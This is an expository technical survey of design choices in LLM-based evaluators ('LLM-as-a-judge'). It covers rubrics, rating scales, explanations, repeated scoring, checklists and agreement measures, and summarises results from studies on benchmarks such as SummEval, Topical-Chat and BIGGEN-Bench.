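# Design choices in LLM-based evaluators: criteria, evaluation steps, explanations, repeated scores, batches and examples

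## What an LLM-based evaluator is and how its quality is measured

An LLM-based evaluator is a large language model that scores a piece of text, such as a news summary or a chatbot's reply, according to written instructions. Many researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". It became common in 2023 as a substitute for two older methods, human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect, and automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. These metrics are cheap, but they count the words a text shares with a reference text written by a person, so a good text that uses different words gets a low score. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the evaluator as a way to combine the scale of automatic metrics with the detailed reasoning of expert raters.

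Two people can use the same model to rate the same summary and get different scores, because each makes their own choices when writing the prompt. They decide whether to define the quality being scored, whether to give the model a procedure, whether to ask for an explanation, how many scores to collect, how many texts to put in one prompt, and whether to include examples with their correct scores.

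### The evaluator as a function

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one token according to those probabilities. When the temperature setting is 0, the program takes the most probable token, and at higher values it draws less probable tokens more often.

An evaluator puts this machinery between a prompt and a number:

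score = g(M(p(c, x)))

Here x is the item, the one text to be scored, and c is everything the prompt says about how to score it: the instruction, the criterion (the quality being scored, such as coherence, with its definition) and the scale. The template p combines x and c into a prompt. M is the model with its sampling settings, and the extraction rule g turns the model's text output into a number. "Evaluator" means the whole composite, so changing any part makes a different evaluator.

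Published definitions of an LLM-based evaluator differ slightly in scope. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines the score as the model's output on a template filled with the item, the scoring criteria and the name of the quality being scored, with no separate rule for extracting the score. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition, in which the inputs include an optional reference answer and the outputs include an explanation and suggestions for improving the text as well as the score.

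The rule for extracting a score from an evaluator's output can change the score. *A Dataset for Evaluating LLM-based Evaluation Functions for Research Question Extraction Task* (Fujisaki, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) includes its extraction rule as a short Python function. The function looks for digits after "Score:" or "Rating:", falls back on the first whole number anywhere in the output, and returns a missing value if there is none. Since the patterns match only whole numbers, it extracts 3 from "Score: 3.5". It extracts 1 from "On a scale of 1 to 5, this deserves a 4" because 1 is the first whole number.

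A short prompt for rating the coherence of a summary could look like this, with letters added to mark its parts:

```
A  You will read a news article and a summary of it.
   Rate the summary's coherence.
B  Coherence means that the sentences follow from one
   another and add up to one organised account.
C  Use whole numbers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).
D  Article: {article}
   Summary: {summary}
E  Reply with the number only.
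   Coherence:
```

Each design choice changes a particular place in the prompt. The criterion, part B, could be omitted or expanded to half a page. Score descriptions, which define what a 2 or a 4 means, would extend part C. Evaluation steps, a numbered procedure for the model to follow, would go between C and D. Scored examples, each with its own article, summary and correct score, would also go there. For batch scoring, part D would contain several summaries, and the instruction in part E would be to score each one.

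Asking for an explanation changes only part E. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) replaced the last lines of the prompt to request a bare score, an analysis followed by a score, or a score followed by an explanation. For repeated scoring, the researcher runs the same prompt several times at a temperature above 0 and averages the scores.

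### Scoring or comparing, with or without a reference

The prompt above scores one item on its own, which Li and colleagues call pointwise evaluation. In pairwise evaluation the model compares two items and picks the better one, and in listwise evaluation it ranks a whole list. Batch scoring, like listwise evaluation, presents many items to the model at once, but each item gets its own score.

According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, models agree with people more closely when they compare outputs than when they score them. However, comparing every pair of 16 summaries takes 120 prompts, while scoring them takes 16, and the comparisons don't show whether even the best summary is good. One format also can't safely replace the other. Li and colleagues warn that an item with a score of 5 may lose a direct comparison to an item with a score of 4, and that a model which picks A over B and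 B over C may not pick A over C.

The designer also chooses whether to include a reference in the prompt, meaning an answer written by a person that the evaluator treats as a standard. (The article in the example is a source, not a reference.) *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested both options on human-rated news summaries, with prompts that differed only in the line holding the reference. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.425 without the reference and 0.402 with it. The reference slightly raised the correlation for relevance, which is whether the summary picks out the important content (0.439 to 0.448), but lowered it for fluency (0.380 to 0.316), plausibly because judging whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't require a second summary.

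### Benchmarks with human judgements

Researchers test an evaluator by running it on a benchmark, a collection of texts that humans have already judged, and computing how closely its judgements agree with the human ones. Four benchmarks matter most for the design choices.

SummEval (Fabbri and Kryściński, 2020) is a dataset of machine-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which experts and crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency and relevance. Later papers give different sizes for it. Chiang and Lee describe 1,600 summaries, 16 for each of 100 articles, rated by three crowd workers and two experts, while *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) describes 1,700 summaries from 17 models, rated by three experts. Two papers that report results on SummEval may therefore have used slightly different data.

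**Topical-Chat** tests how well evaluators score dialogue. The version that Chiang and Lee describe has 60 conversations, each with an interesting fact and six candidate replies, for 360 replies in all. The usual criteria are naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. Groundedness is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the reply uses the fact.

BIGGEN-Bench covers 77 tasks that test nine abilities of language models. Each item has its own scoring criteria, whereas SummEval applies the same four criteria to every item.

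**RewardBench** consists of prompts with two responses each, one of which is marked as the better, across chat, reasoning and safety.

A benchmark's make-up affects the figures it produces. Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* that most SummEval summaries have perfect or nearly perfect human scores for consistency. An evaluator's correlation with human scores on that criterion therefore depends heavily on how it scores the minority of bad summaries. Wang and colleagues found that when a benchmark's human raters relied on a reference text, simple word-overlap metrics look very good and an LLM-based evaluator can lose its advantage.

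### Measures of agreement

Most papers report an evaluator's agreement with humans using one of three kinds of correlation. All three range from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

**Pearson correlation** (r) measures how close the two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line. With human scores h and evaluator scores e, and a bar for the mean,

r = Σ(h − h̄)(e − ē) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(e − ē)²)

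**Spearman correlation** (ρ) applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so it measures only how well the evaluator orders the items.

**Kendall correlation** (τ) takes the number of item pairs that the evaluator orders as people do, subtracts the number it orders the other way, and divides the result by the total number of pairs.

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks the item that people picked. It suits RewardBench, where each human judgement is a choice between two responses. When there are no ties and both measures are computed over the same pairs, it gives the same information as Kendall's τ, since τ = 2 × accuracy − 1.

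Unlike the other four measures, **Krippendorff's alpha** measures whether raters give the same scores more often than chance would produce. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between raters on the same item and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to items at random. For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually the squared difference between scores. Alpha is 1 when ratings are identical, about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. Researchers mostly use alpha to check how well human raters agree with one another, but they can also include an LLM-based evaluator as one of the raters.

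A made-up example with five items shows how an evaluator can do well on one measure and less well on another. The human column gives each item's average score from several raters. Evaluator A ranks the items perfectly but gives each item a score one point too high. Evaluator B's scores are at about the right level overall, but it swaps the order of items 2 and 3.

| | Human | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
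|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Item 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Item 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Item 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Pearson | | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Spearman | | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Kendall | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 100% | 90% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | | 0.64 | 0.96 |

A is the better evaluator by every correlation, but B is better by alpha. Which one to prefer depends on the use. A's extra point does no harm when the goal is to find out which of several systems writes the best summaries. But if a company publishes only summaries that score at least 3, people and B would let through only items 4 and 5, while A would also let through items 2 and 3. Jain and colleagues found a similar gap in a real evaluator, which could have a different score distribution from the human raters and still rank summaries competitively. A high correlation is therefore no evidence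 that a summary the evaluator scores 4 would also get a 4 from a person.

Ties can give coarse scores a higher Kendall's τ than finer scores that carry more information. Suppose a third evaluator gives the five items 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, which ties items 2 and 3. The common version of τ that corrects for ties is then 0.95. Without the tie, τ would be 1.00 if the two items were in the right order and 0.80 if they were in the wrong one, or 0.90 on average if the order were random. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, saw this on SummEval. Finer, decimal scores raised their GPT-4 evaluator's average Spearman correlation from 0.502 to 0.514 but lowered its Kendall correlation from 0.446 to 0.418, and they regard the higher Kendall figure as an unfair product of ties. If an evaluator gives every item the same score, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

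The correlation also depends on how the items are grouped. On SummEval, a researcher can compute one correlation over all the summaries, or compute one for each article's 16 summaries and average the results. The second method ignores any tendency of the evaluator to score all the summaries of one article too high. The two methods can give very different results. On Topical-Chat's groundedness criterion, one evaluator that Chiang and Lee tested had a Pearson correlation of 0.358 over the whole dataset and 0.666 averaged over conversations. They report that the two methods mostly agree on which evaluators are better, so either will do within one study, but figures from two papers are hard to compare unless both used the same method.

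### When the human raters disagree

All these measures treat the human ratings as correct, but the ratings are sometimes poor. The G-EVAL paper mentions a study in which people compared summaries by professional writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. The judges' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.07, barely above chance. An evaluator that disagrees with such judgements is not necessarily wrong.

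Fujisaki and colleagues had the same difficulty with a harder kind of text. Three annotators judged how well GPT-4 had extracted the research question from each of 104 papers in computational linguistics. Agreement was too low by Krippendorff's alpha, so the researchers kept only those cases in which at least two of the three gave the same rating, 217 out of 312. That gives a cleaner target, though probably an easier one as well, since the cases that divided the annotators are gone. (The evaluators still agreed with people much less than they had on news summaries.)

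One remedy is to report how well people agree with one another as a yardstick. For Topical-Chat, *BatchEval* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) lists Pearson correlations between human annotators of 0.486 for naturalness and 0.710 for overall quality, with an average of 0.568 over five criteria. Several LLM-based evaluators in the same comparison score higher than that. However, benchmarks usually average the ratings of several people, which cancels out some of each person's quirks, and it is easier to agree with a steady average than with another individual. A higher correlation therefore doesn't show that an evaluator judges better than people do.

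### Seven early evaluators and their features

The methods that shaped later work appeared between March 2023 and around the end of that year. Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a one-sentence definition of the criterion and a scale. Jain and colleagues gave GPT-3 little more than four scored examples. G-EVAL added evaluation steps that the model itself had written. Chiang and Lee tested which of G-EVAL's components helped, and also asked the model for an explanation.

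Liu and colleagues introduced AutoCalibrate, in which GPT-4 drafts criteria from human-scored examples and the researcher keeps the draft that agrees best with the human scores. In *CoAScore* (Gong and Mao, 2023), the model first names and scores several qualities related to the one of interest, then scores that one given those results. BatchEval scores ten items per prompt and regroups them between rounds.

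Fujisaki and colleagues sorted the seven by their features. The following grid is adapted from theirs.

| Evaluator | Criteria | Evaluation steps | Batches | Several scores | Explanation | Scored examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCalibrate, by Liu and colleagues | written by GPT-4 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| ChatGPT evaluator, by Wang and colleagues | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
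| G-EVAL, by Liu and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Chiang and Lee | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| BatchEval, by Yuan and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CoAScore, by Gong and Mao | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Jain and colleagues | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The grid is useful, but it simplifies several of the methods. Its most misleading entry is the "yes" for evaluation steps in the row for Chiang and Lee. They tested the steps, found that these did not reliably help, and called them optional. Their main experiments with explanations leave the steps out. Fujisaki and colleagues included the steps when they ran the method, so their results are for a combination that Chiang and Lee did not particularly recommend.

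Both the "yes" and the "no" entries in the explanation column can mislead. AutoCalibrate is marked "yes", but its prompt for summaries requests reasoning only after the score, and its settings cap the output at 20 tokens, enough for a number and perhaps a dozen words. BatchEval is also marked "yes", and it has the model analyse every item before scoring any. The ChatGPT evaluator is marked "no", although ChatGPT tended to justify its scores without being asked. The sample output that Fujisaki and colleagues print for this method is a score of 95 followed by a long paragraph of reasons.

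CoAScore and the ChatGPT evaluator have identical rows in the grid by Fujisaki and colleagues, although one scores in a single pass and the other goes through three stages. The grid marks this difference only in a note on a column for the quality being scored. The row for Jain and colleagues also needs a qualification, because their prompt never defines consistency but does use the word as the label in front of each score. "Several scores" covers two procedures. G-EVAL with GPT-4 draws 20 scores from an unchanged prompt, whereas BatchEval scores each item in five rounds, next to different items each time.

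## Criteria, score descriptions and rating scales

Six of the seven early evaluators put a written criterion in the prompt. A criterion can be a single word or a page of instructions, and a person or a model can write it. The designer also has to choose a scale and decide whether the model scores one quality at a time.

### How much the prompt explains

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) compares prompts with increasing amounts of instruction. The generic prompt contains only an instruction to rate the quality of a response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The next level adds the name of the criterion, and the full rubric adds a definition and a description of each score. A designer can also add a reference answer. "Rubric" usually means a criterion with its score descriptions, although some papers use it for a list of yes/no requirements.

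One of their criteria, "logicality", comes from a dataset of short stories. Suppose the item is this invented story:

> Mia's car broke down on the way to work. A mechanic towed it away and repaired it. The next morning the car drove itself into her kitchen and asked for coffee.

If the prompt gives only the word "logicality" and a scale from 1 to 5, the score depends on how the model interprets the word. A story with a talking car and a sensible order of events deserves a 4 or a 5 if the word refers to the order of events, but could get a 2 if it refers to realism.

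The full rubric defines logicality as how much the story obeys common sense. A story full of absurd things scores 1, one that roughly makes sense scores 3, and one that largely makes sense "except one or two things" scores 4. With these descriptions, Mia's story gets a 4, or perhaps a 3 from a strict reader. Other raters could reasonably have decided that one talking car ruins a story. The rubric states which convention these raters followed, which a model couldn't work out from the word "logicality" alone.

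### Where criteria come from

The criteria for a benchmark usually come from the guidelines that its human raters used. For a new task, people have to write the criteria themselves, and they rarely get them right before seeing some outputs. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, watched 15 practitioners write and revise criteria in a tool that showed the model's verdict beside the one they expected. The participants made their criteria more specific or more general, but they also switched to other evaluator models and changed their own judgements. Researchers call this gradual change of standards "criteria drift". It can be useful because a surprising output often exposes a gap in the criterion. However, if people revise their judgements after seeing the model's, agreement between the two is no longer an independent test of the evaluator.

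AutoCalibrate, which Liu and colleagues introduced, gets the criteria from human scores instead. It works as follows:

1. The researcher collects items that experts have already scored.
2. GPT-4 gets a small random selection of these items with their scores and drafts criteria that would explain the scores. The program repeats this with other selections, at a temperature of 1, to get a varied pool of drafts.
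3. GPT-4 scores the expert-scored items with each draft in turn, at a temperature of 0. The program keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts'.
4. For each remaining draft, the program collects the items on which GPT-4 and the experts disagreed strongly. GPT-4 gets some of them and revises the draft. The prompt suggests changing a part, paraphrasing, or adding an aspect that the draft missed.
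5. The program tests the revisions in the same way and returns the best criteria from the whole pool.

In one revision of a fluency criterion, GPT-4 added that a summary should have the right format and not be a list of bullet points. The Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.64.

Adding AutoCalibrate's criteria to a GPT-4 prompt raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.493 to 0.529 on SummEval and from 0.578 to 0.638 on NewsRoom, another set of news summaries. On QAGS, which tests whether summaries contain claims that the source doesn't support, the correlation rose from 0.643 to 0.703. Drafting and revising the criteria both helped. For relevance on NewsRoom, the correlation was 0.574 without criteria, 0.619 with unrevised criteria and 0.656 with revised ones.

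The best drafts had no typical form and ranged from about 60 to 600 words. Shorter drafts tended to suit fluency and coherence, and longer ones informativeness and unsupported claims. A designer who copies the method should hold back some scored items and test the chosen draft on them. The best of many drafts will have been chosen partly because of luck on the items used for selection, and only a test on other items can show how much luck contributed.

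In Gong and Mao's CoAScore, ChatGPT first breaks the criterion into related qualities, called aspects. For the coherence of a summary, it listed logical flow, consistency, relevance, cohesive devices (linking words and phrases) and conciseness, each with a description. ChatGPT then scores the item on all the aspects in one call. In a last call, it scores the item on the original criterion, with the aspects, their descriptions and their scores in the prompt. The list of aspects doesn't depend on the item, so a designer can generate it once and reuse it. The method doesn't need human scores.

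On SummEval, the average Spearman correlation was 0.361 for direct scoring, 0.413 with five aspects, 0.431 with ten and 0.387 with twenty. With ten aspects, the correlation rose most for relevance, from 0.277 to 0.478. It also rose for coherence, from 0.440 to 0.541, but fell for consistency, from 0.366 to 0.339.

Most of CoAScore's benefit seems to come from the aspect scores. When Gong and Mao kept the aspects but left out their scores, CoAScore did worse than direct scoring, and with random scores it did worst. The last call added little. On a set of generated stories, averaging ten aspect scores instead gave a Spearman correlation of 0.410, against 0.414 for the full method.

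Neither method did well on the harder task of judging extracted research questions. Fujisaki and colleagues found Spearman correlations between −0.134 and 0.165, and AutoCalibrate gave every item the same score on one of the three qualities.

### Checklists and item-specific rubrics

A checklist replaces one broad judgement with several narrow yes-or-no questions for the model to answer. In CheckEval, an evaluator from 2024, people write the questions for a criterion such as fluency, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. Other checklists are specific to one item. For a trivia item, a question might be "Does the response give the height of Mount Everest as 8,849 metres?" InFoBench has 2,500 hand-written questions for 500 instructions, and for WildBench two language models wrote five to ten questions per task.

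Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested whether checklists improve evaluators' agreement with people. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, including using a basic prompt, taking possible answers into account, making the lists half as long or one and a half times as long, and criticising and rewriting its own list. Eight evaluator models judged 885 pairs of responses and scored 250 single responses from 1 to 5.

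They also tried using the checklist only where the model seemed unsure. Each model first judged an item ten times without a checklist, and used the checklist only if the ten verdicts disagreed enough. This selective use led to a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type in pairwise comparison, but to no significant improvement in direct scoring.

In pairwise comparison, six of the eight models did worst without a checklist, and no method of writing checklists was best in every case. The result for direct scoring is hard to interpret because the three experts who rated those responses agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.353 on the easier half and 0.519 on the harder half. Many checklist questions that did not improve the correlation also closely resembled questions people had written. The experts may not have based their overall scores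 on the requirements they would have put in a checklist.

Rubrics from 2026 often combine checklists with criteria specific to each task. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several kinds of thinking, breaks the ideal response into independent checklist items that each test one thing. The evaluator marks each item as met or unmet, with partial credit. Some items are negative, so a response can also lose credit for a specific mistake.

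An evaluator may not apply a criterion even when it is narrow. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with written criteria. Another model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, but the conversation and response stayed the same. The evaluator reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of the responses by one model and 32.2% of those by another.

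Those figures probably overstate the problem, because an unchanged verdict can be correct. For example, if a criterion is that the response recommends seeing a doctor and its opposite is that the response advises against it, a response that mentions no doctor should get a "no" on both. But such cases would have to be very common to account for unchanged verdicts in 67.8% and 83.2% of the pairs.

### How much criteria improve agreement

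Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the value of criteria by removing them from the prompt, using BIGGEN-Bench, which has hand-written criteria. The full prompt contains a reference answer that deserves a 5, a general statement of what to judge, and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The model writes feedback and then a score. The researchers sampled five scores per item and averaged them.

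The table gives the correlation with human scores. "Criteria" covers both the general statement and the score descriptions.

| Prompt contains | GPT-4o, feedback first | GPT-4o, score only | Llama 3.1 70B, feedback first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.581 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.346 |

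Removing the criteria lowers correlation more than removing the reference does, and removing both lowers it by more than the two separate losses combined. Criteria raise GPT-4o's correlation by 0.075 when the prompt includes a reference and by 0.151 when it doesn't. The criteria and the reference overlap, presumably because a model can infer much of the criteria from an excellent answer. Llama, the weaker model, depends more heavily on both.

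Krippendorff's alpha among GPT-4o's five scores fell only slightly, from 0.908 with the full prompt to 0.896 with neither criteria nor reference. The scores were therefore almost as repeatable, but they were further from the human ones. A designer who checks only repeatability would miss this difference.

Repeatability fell somewhat more on EvalBiasBench, a benchmark with answers built to exploit evaluators' biases, where GPT-4o's alpha dropped from 0.865 to 0.811. GPT-4o was instructed to write the criteria for this benchmark so that biased answers would score lower.

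Yamauchi and colleagues then removed only some of the score descriptions. Describing just scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation, though only slightly higher than describing all five. The model can apparently infer the middle of the scale from descriptions of the ends. Liu and colleagues had similarly found with AutoCalibrate that drafts describing good and bad summaries in general did about as well as drafts describing each score. This makes rubrics easier to write for most designers, because the difference between a 3 and a 4 is usually the hardest part to describe.

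How scores were combined mattered about as much as the reference. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.635 when it gave one score at temperature 0. Taking the majority vote of five sampled scores gave 0.647, the median 0.648 and the mean 0.666. When the samples are split between 4 and 5, the mean falls between them, while a majority vote returns one or the other. The mean gave the highest correlation for both models with every version of the prompt. The majority vote and the median usually beat the single score too, but not for Llama without criteria (0.519 and 0.520, against 0.524).

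The table also shows when writing feedback before the score helps. With the full prompt, GPT-4o did equally well without feedback. With neither criteria nor reference, feedback raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. When the criteria were missing, it also made the scores more repeatable, raising alpha from 0.818 to 0.909. One plausible explanation is that the model generates its own criteria while writing the feedback and then applies them consistently. Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that averaging several scores without feedback is more efficient when the criteria are good. They tested two models, in English only.

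### When a detailed rubric adds little

Murugadoss and colleagues got a less encouraging result on eight datasets with 34 criteria. GPT-4 Turbo's average Pearson correlation was 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full rubric, so nearly all of the improvement came from the name. Smaller models such as Llama 3 8B gained more from the rubric (0.294 to 0.352), but Phi-3 Medium's correlation fell (0.367 to 0.334).

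The averages over all models hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | What the models scored | Generic prompt | Name only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheNextChapter | short stories | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| Hanna | short stories | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.318 |
| Roscoe | step-by-step reasoning | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| SummEval | news summaries | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| Topical-Chat | dialogue replies | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
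| Flask | answers to varied problems | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| OpinSummEval | summaries of reviews | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.328 |
| InstruSum | summaries written to instructions | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.153 |

Task difficulty may explain why rubrics helped on stories and reasoning, but it doesn't explain the results on Flask and InstruSum. Flask includes mathematics and coding problems, and the models agreed with people less on InstruSum than on any other dataset, yet the full rubric helped on neither. The choice of model made a big difference on Flask's criterion of logical correctness, where GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.68 and Llama 3 70B only 0.34. A description of what a score of 2 means won't much help a model that can't tell whether a proof is right.

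A better explanation is that a rubric helps when it contains information the model lacks. "Fluency" is a common word, and the models' correlation on it stayed at about 0.31 whatever the prompt contained. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model's own predictions, did better than any prompt (0.430) without any instructions. "Logicality" in a story and "surprise" have less settled meanings, so the rubric has to explain how the raters understood them.

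BIGGEN-Bench is an extreme case because its criteria are specific to each item. Without them, a model lacks information about which of many possible requirements matters for the response. A reference answer restores some of that information, which would also explain why it makes up for part of the loss when criteria are removed. Without a reference answer, which makes the two studies more alike, criteria improved GPT-4o's results on BIGGEN-Bench by 0.151, while going from a generic prompt to a full rubric improved GPT-4 Turbo's results by 0.055.

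Yamauchi and colleagues removed both the general statement and the score descriptions, whereas the middle prompt in *Evaluating the Evaluator* still names the quality to be judged. Where the comparisons overlap, both show that descriptions of the middle scores add little once the model knows what to judge. AutoCalibrate's gains on SummEval are consistent with this, because its criteria contain information about how particular experts scored, which a general definition would not supply.

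This is an inference from two studies that used different models and datasets. A direct test would compare familiar and unfamiliar criteria on both easy and hard tasks.

More text can also reduce agreement with people. On insightfulness, the models' correlation with people fell from 0.444 when the prompt gave only the criterion's name to 0.339 when it gave the full rubric. A designer who has some human scores should therefore test both versions against them before paying for the extra tokens on every call.

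### Several criteria in one call

An evaluator that scores four criteria separately has to process the article and the summary four times. Asking for all four scores in one call avoids this repetition, but the model writes its answer from left to right, so each score becomes part of the text that the next one is based on.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate SummEval summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single answer. Its coherence and consistency scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts. A summary can read well and get the facts wrong, but GPT-4 almost never gave a summary a high score for coherence and a low one for consistency. Stureborg and colleagues call this anchoring, after people's tendency to stay close to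 the first number they hear.

The correlation alone can't show that scoring the two qualities in the same call caused the confusion, because a model could also confuse them in separate calls. In a more direct second experiment, they moved coherence to different places in the list and measured how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed with the experts'. Kendall's τ was 0.400 in first place, 0.391 in second, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth. Agreement was lower when coherence wasn't first, but by much less than the figure of 0.979 would suggest.

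These models are now old, but a newer experiment shows that a score already in the prompt can still influence the next one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a randomly chosen "prior score" below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier score reduced the effect.

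That experiment used an old score for the same quality, which could reasonably count as evidence, rather than several criteria in one call. The exact number also seemed to matter less than whether a score was present. The random aspect scores in CoAScore are closer to the multi-criteria case, since they also pulled the final score away from the human score.

A related worry is the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the scores on every criterion. Human raters are prone to it too, so they are the useful comparison. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited 12 models that score essays, using analyses fixed in advance. The planned comparison suggested that the models' halo was at least as strong as that of trained human raters. But in a check where models and people used the same scoring scheme, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater, so it is still unclear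 how models compare with people.

Current practice leans towards scoring each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this for its main results, citing the halo effect, and adds runs with the whole rubric in one call for comparison. Separate calls are safer when the differences between criteria matter, for example when a high fluency score must not hide a factual error. If the designer will average the scores anyway, one call may be enough, provided the most important criterion comes first.

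### Choosing the scale

A scale with few scores produces many ties, but a model may not use the extra scores on a longer one. When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for scores from 1 to 100, most of the answers were between 70 and 100, and 90 and 95 were far more common than 92. The models rarely gave scores from 1 to 60.

On SummEval, GPT-4's average Kendall correlation with the experts was 0.339 when it scored summaries from 1 to 5, 0.428 from 1 to 10, and 0.383 from 1 to 100. The best scale was 1 to 100 for coherence and 1 to 10 for relevance.

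Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, seem to contradict this. They had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0 to 5 scale and lowest on the 0 to 10 scale. MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, was an exception to this ranking.

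The two experiments had different rules on fractions, which could explain the conflict. Li and Zhao's team let all raters use fractions, so a scale from 0 to 5 didn't force ties. Stureborg and colleagues asked for whole numbers on their main scales. When they allowed steps of a third of a point between 1 and 5, the correlation rose from 0.339 to 0.413, close to the result for 1 to 10. A short scale with fractions may therefore be as good as a longer one.

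The measures also differ. The newer study used the intraclass correlation. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it also falls when a model scores too high or too low overall. Such shifts can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1,000, although the models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

Scores from different scales are also not interchangeable, so you can't halve a score out of 10 to get the score the model would have given out of 5. In the study of grading scales, the same model gave consistent results across scales on more objective tasks, such as rating how similar two sentences are, but its results were substantially less consistent on SummEval and MT-Bench.

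Even the direction of the scale matters. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept every description the same but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant bad. They then converted each reversed score s back to the original scale as 6 − s. A model that follows the descriptions should end up with the same score it gave on the original scale.

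Because models also vary when nothing changes, the researchers ran the original prompt twice and calculated

excess disagreement = A_repeat − A_reversed

where A_repeat is the share of items with the same score in both ordinary runs, and A_reversed is the share with the same score after the reversal. On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores but kept only 80.8% after the reversal, an excess of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 kept about as many, 81.9%, but it repeated only 86.2% in the first place, so the reversal accounts for just 4.2 points. Without the repeated run, the two models would have looked equally sensitive.

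The excess was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven models and five benchmarks. The larger of two Qwen models did worse than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks, so using a larger model doesn't reliably fix the problem. The models apparently treat a high number as praise to some extent, regardless of its meaning in the prompt. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each item in both directions and averaging the results, which doubles the number of calls but didn't reduce agreement with people. Avoiding scales on which 1 is best is a precaution that needs no extra calls.

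### Rewording the rubric

Rewording or reordering a rubric without changing its meaning should not affect verdicts, but it changes some of them, as changing the numbers does. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes. As with reversed scales, the flip rate means little until one subtracts the share that changes when the model gets the identical prompt again.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often rewriting a safety policy changes an evaluator's verdict on whether a response breaks it. Moving the policy's exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front, with no change in content, changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, after subtracting the share that changed when the identical prompt was repeated. The subtraction matters for GPT-5.4-mini, because each rewrite changed 7 to 9% of its verdicts but repeating the identical prompt changed 6.8%.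 Its overall excess was 1.1%, too small to distinguish from chance.

In *JudgeSense* (2026), which covers 25 models and four tasks, rewording the prompt lowered agreement more than repeating it did in almost every case. Agreement fell most on coherence for nearly every model. Coherence is a vague quality, so the prompt's wording can easily influence the result.

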